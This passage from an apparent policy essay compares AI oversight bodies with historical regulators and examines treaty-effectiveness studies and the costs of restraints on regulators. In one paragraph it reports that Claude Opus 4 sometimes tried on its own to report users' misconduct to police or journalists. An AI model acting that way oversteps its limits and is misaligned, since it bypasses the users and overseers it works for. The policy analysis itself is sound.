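| Civil Aeronautics Board | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | No | – | Partly |
| Office of Technology Assessment | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
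| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| EU AI Office | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, but unused | – | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| US Commerce Department's AI reviews | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| California, under SB 53 | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | – | – | Partly | Yes |
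| UN scientific panel on AI | No | Yes | No | No | – | Yes | Partly | – |

### Combinations that failed

A strength in one column rarely makes up for a weakness in another, because an oversight body has to learn of a danger, understand it, order a remedy and get the order obeyed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each step independently has a 60 percent chance of success. All four then succeed only 13 percent of the time. If three steps have a 90 percent chance and the fourth has 20, the result is about the same, at 15 percent. Perfecting the three strong steps would raise it only to 20 percent, while doubling the weak step's chance would raise it to 29. This may explain why more inspectors would have done little for the IAEA in North Korea, where the weak step was the response of other governments.

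The most common gap in the table is a lack of authority in institutions that have knowledge. Such institutions can still be effective when the people with authority want to hear their findings, as most recipients of the National Transportation Safety Board's advice apparently do, but they fail when the findings are unwelcome. The Office of Technology Assessment reported to legislators who could close it, and Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to new American models for 17 days at the White House's request.

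Authority without knowledge is probably more dangerous, because official approval reassures people. Passengers boarded the 737 MAX believing the FAA had checked it. A similar problem could arise under the federal AI law that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a company could release its model anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a short extension instead of automatic permission.

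The order in which a government builds its oversight also matters. Under OpenAI's proposal, Congress could override state laws on frontier risks in a single vote, but the federal tests meant to replace them could take years to develop. Khan also warns that new agencies often underdeliver when they have to build several unfamiliar functions at once. CAISI would set standards, test models and certify private assessors with the same few experts.

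The Atomic Energy Commission had both knowledge and authority but failed because it lacked independence. A body can also meet every need on the list and still have a job that should not exist. Better staff or more money would not have helped the Civil Aeronautics Board much, because competition could set air fares better than any board.

The easiest way for a dissatisfied government to weaken an oversight institution is to withhold its funding. Congress ended the Office of Technology Assessment by not funding it, and unpaid American contributions left the OPCW planning to pause its work. The draft Great American AI Act included fees from developers, which would make an AI regulator less dependent on Congress but more dependent on the companies it regulates.

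### The Center for a New American Security's three capacities

Egan, Michaels and Withers, in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, use a shorter list. They wrote it in November 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and it concerns only the US federal government. They name three capacities:

- Situational awareness is the ability to detect new AI capabilities and risks and understand what they mean for the country.
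- Policy agility is the ability to change rules quickly when a risk appears.
- Incident response is the ability to contain an AI accident or attack and learn from it.

Studying models, writing rules and preparing for accidents are supposed to strengthen one another. Officials who know what models can do will write better rules and prepare for the likely accidents, and they will learn more about the models and the rules from each accident.

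Situational awareness covers the first two needs in the table. Egan and colleagues explain that companies may stop volunteering information because candour can hurt them. Anthropic was criticised for disclosing that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users' serious misconduct to the police or journalists, though similar behaviour later appeared in tests of several rival models. Lawyers reportedly advised one frontier developer not to help the government test for weapons risks, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation.

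Egan and colleagues therefore want better legal protection for employees who report dangers. The other cases support this, since insiders have sometimes revealed what official channels missed. A defector exposed the size of the Soviet biological programme, and the Atomic Energy Commission's own engineers revealed their doubts about emergency cooling. In 2024 anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that their contracts required them to tell the company if they contacted regulators. OpenAI released former employees from such agreements after a public outcry.

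Policy agility corresponds to speed and part of authority. An ordinary federal rule can take two to three years. The length of the software tasks that models could complete nearly tripled in the 180 days between President Trump's January 2025 order on AI and the action plan it called for. Egan and colleagues want officials to write playbooks in advance that list the legal powers available for each kind of danger and the people who must be told. They also want regular reports to Congress, quarterly at first, so that legislators learn early where those powers fall short.

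Incident response is a useful addition because none of the eight needs covers limiting the damage after something goes wrong. Britain's institute, for example, can find that a model can break into a company's network, but hospitals and banks still need people who can restore their systems after an attack.

None of the three capacities covers steady funding, although Egan and colleagues separately ask Congress to give CAISI $59.2 million a year, about four times its 2026 funding. The more serious omissions are independence, restraints and consequences for refusal. Egan and colleagues want a plan for compulsory testing in case voluntary access fails, and they say that agility must not weaken democratic accountability. But two White House offices would lead the group responsible for national security risks from AI.

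The letter that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 was agile policy if judged only by speed, but it came without a detailed explanation or a right of appeal. A government could improve all three capacities without fixing either problem.

### Whether treaties work

For international bodies, there is statistical evidence as well as case histories. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, summarises a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) that they published with colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. The analysis covered 53 treaties. According to an interview in Nautilus, the researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine.

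The studies measured outcomes as different as trade, pollution and torture. To compare them, the researchers converted each result into a z-statistic, which is roughly the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. An effect of 10 with an uncertainty of 5 gives a z-statistic of 2, and so does an effect of 1 with an uncertainty of 0.5. The method is therefore better at detecting whether treaties had effects than at showing how large the effects were.

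Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The analysis found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security, though Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that some of these treaties may lack good studies. A few treaties may have done harm. The studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to an increase in child labour, possibly because repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

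The researchers also compared four design features in treaties outside trade and finance. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only feature associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties without enforcement are unlikely to be worth the effort in these fields. This is discouraging for international AI arrangements, most of which rely on sharing information.

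But the finding about enforcement depends on very few treaties, as the numbers in Down To Earth's *More harm than good* show.

| Field | Treaties studied | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

Outside trade and finance, only two treaties in the analysis had any enforcement, and both were environmental. The analysis therefore cannot show whether enforcement would improve a security treaty, the kind a treaty on dangerous AI would most resemble. It also provides little evidence about the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can suspend a violator's rights. The analysis either left that treaty out or did not count suspension as enforcement.

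Eleven of the trade and finance treaties had no enforcement mechanism, yet the group as a whole did well. A likely reason is that members benefit from complying, since a country that opens its markets usually gets access to other markets in return. This somewhat supports plans that offer advanced chips to countries that accept inspection, although a country may value its own AI programme more than the chips.

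Treaties negotiated by smaller groups also tended to do better, though Poirier and Hoffman call this pattern only suggestive. Perhaps this is because every additional country can ask for a weaker clause. If the pattern holds for AI, talks between Washington and Beijing are more promising than a dialogue among 193 UN members. Poirier and Hoffman also found larger effects when studies measured them at signing rather than at ratification or when the treaty became binding. They think the negotiations themselves may change how governments behave, but governments may also sign when they already planned to change.

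### Restraints and what they cost

A government that fears overreach can limit an oversight body in several ways, but each makes the body slower or weaker.

A sunset clause can remove a useful power by accident. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden had used to make AI developers report their safety tests, lapsed on 30 September 2025. So did another American law, which protected companies that shared information about cyber threats with the government. According to Egan and colleagues, Congress had renewed neither by 1 November. Without that protection, companies had less reason to report threats, whether or not Congress intended this. A sunset clause does less harm to a power to block models, which a government should rarely use, than to a testing office, whose staff may leave if they expect it to close.

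A body with a narrow mandate can still act quickly. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can issue emergency orders to civilian federal agencies, and in 2024 it gave them two days to disconnect a flawed product. The law requires it to use the "least intrusive means possible" for the shortest practicable period. Its reach is limited, since the orders do not bind private companies in general, or military and intelligence systems.

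For AI, a narrow mandate usually covers only catastrophic risks. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves out fraud, privacy and discrimination, which makes the regulator's job more manageable. But two of the dangers the proposal includes, loss of human control and AI that improves itself, have no accepted measure.

Judicial review protects companies from arbitrary decisions. As with the rival bills in Congress, its drawbacks depend largely on whether a model stays in use during the case. Review also encourages officials to collect more evidence and write longer justifications, because a judge may later ask for them.

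Public consultation also adds delay. American agencies can skip it for "good cause", and can issue a rule first and invite comments later. Critics say that agencies overuse this shortcut to get controversial rules through. A regulator could reduce the risk of overuse by reserving the shortcut for short-lived orders.

Publishing findings lets outsiders catch a regulator's mistakes and makes it harder for officials to hide inconvenient results, as the Atomic Energy Commission tried to do. But detailed findings can help attackers or reveal trade secrets, and a company that expects publicity may volunteer less. Redaction reduces these risks, but a company that chooses what to redact could leave out something important. Khan suggests that developers also file an unredacted version with a regulator, which could check for such omissions. The regulator would then hold secrets that a thief or a hostile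 official might want.

Dividing powers among several bodies makes it harder for one official to misuse them. It also makes it safer to close one of the bodies. When Congress abolished the Civil Aeronautics Board, the FAA could go on regulating safety because that job was already separate from the board's. But division makes coordination harder. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, an official commission found that American agencies together had enough intelligence to anticipate the attacks but had not combined it. Division can also spread a few AI experts across so many agencies that none has enough of them.

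Some restraints can undermine others. A sunset clause gives a company a reason to prolong a court case until the power expires, and a narrow mandate makes it more likely that a court will have to decide whether a new danger is covered. A government that adopted every restraint in its strictest form could end up with a body that employed good experts but almost never acted on their findings.

### Reasoning from a few well-known cases

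Fourteen bodies are too few to show which of the eight needs matters most. If each need can be met, partly met or unmet, there are 3<sup>8</sup>, or 6,561, possible combinations, and the table contains at most fourteen. The list of needs also comes from the cases it is supposed to explain, so it naturally fits them. The sample is unusual too, because these are well-known cases, and historians write more about disasters and dramatic closures than about regulators that quietly prevented accidents. Most of the cases also involve the United States.

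Comparing more cases helps less than one might expect. No country has built a nuclear weapon while subject to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its safeguards, according to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* This is weaker evidence for the treaty than it looks, because countries choose whether to join. Suppose 90 countries don't want a bomb and join, while ten want one and stay out, and five of those ten build one. No members and half the non-members would have a bomb, even though the treaty had changed nothing.

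CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reviews attempts to solve this problem. Of 13 statistical studies, six linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt, comparing members with non-members that had seemed similarly likely to join. They estimated that a member had a 1.14 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 6.65 percent for a non-member.

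That is nearly a sixfold difference, and hidden differences between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide it, so such differences may exist. The result is still better evidence about this treaty than the meta-analysis's overall finding on security treaties, which averages over very different agreements. Hidden differences will also affect studies of AI oversight. If companies that volunteer for testing have fewer accidents, that may be because careful companies are more likely to volunteer.

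People can also misread a familiar case. Egan and colleagues cite nuclear power to warn that one accident can stop a technology for decades. They blame the public reaction to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl for the end of America's nuclear expansion. The accidents certainly hurt the industry, but American utilities stopped ordering new reactors in 1978, the year before Three Mile Island.

Egan and colleagues also present Europe as a warning about regulation, though they acknowledge other causes. European organisations contributed to almost a fifth of notable AI models in 2021 but only 5.2 percent in 2024. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began only in August 2025, after this decline, but earlier laws such as Europe's data protection rules may have contributed to it.
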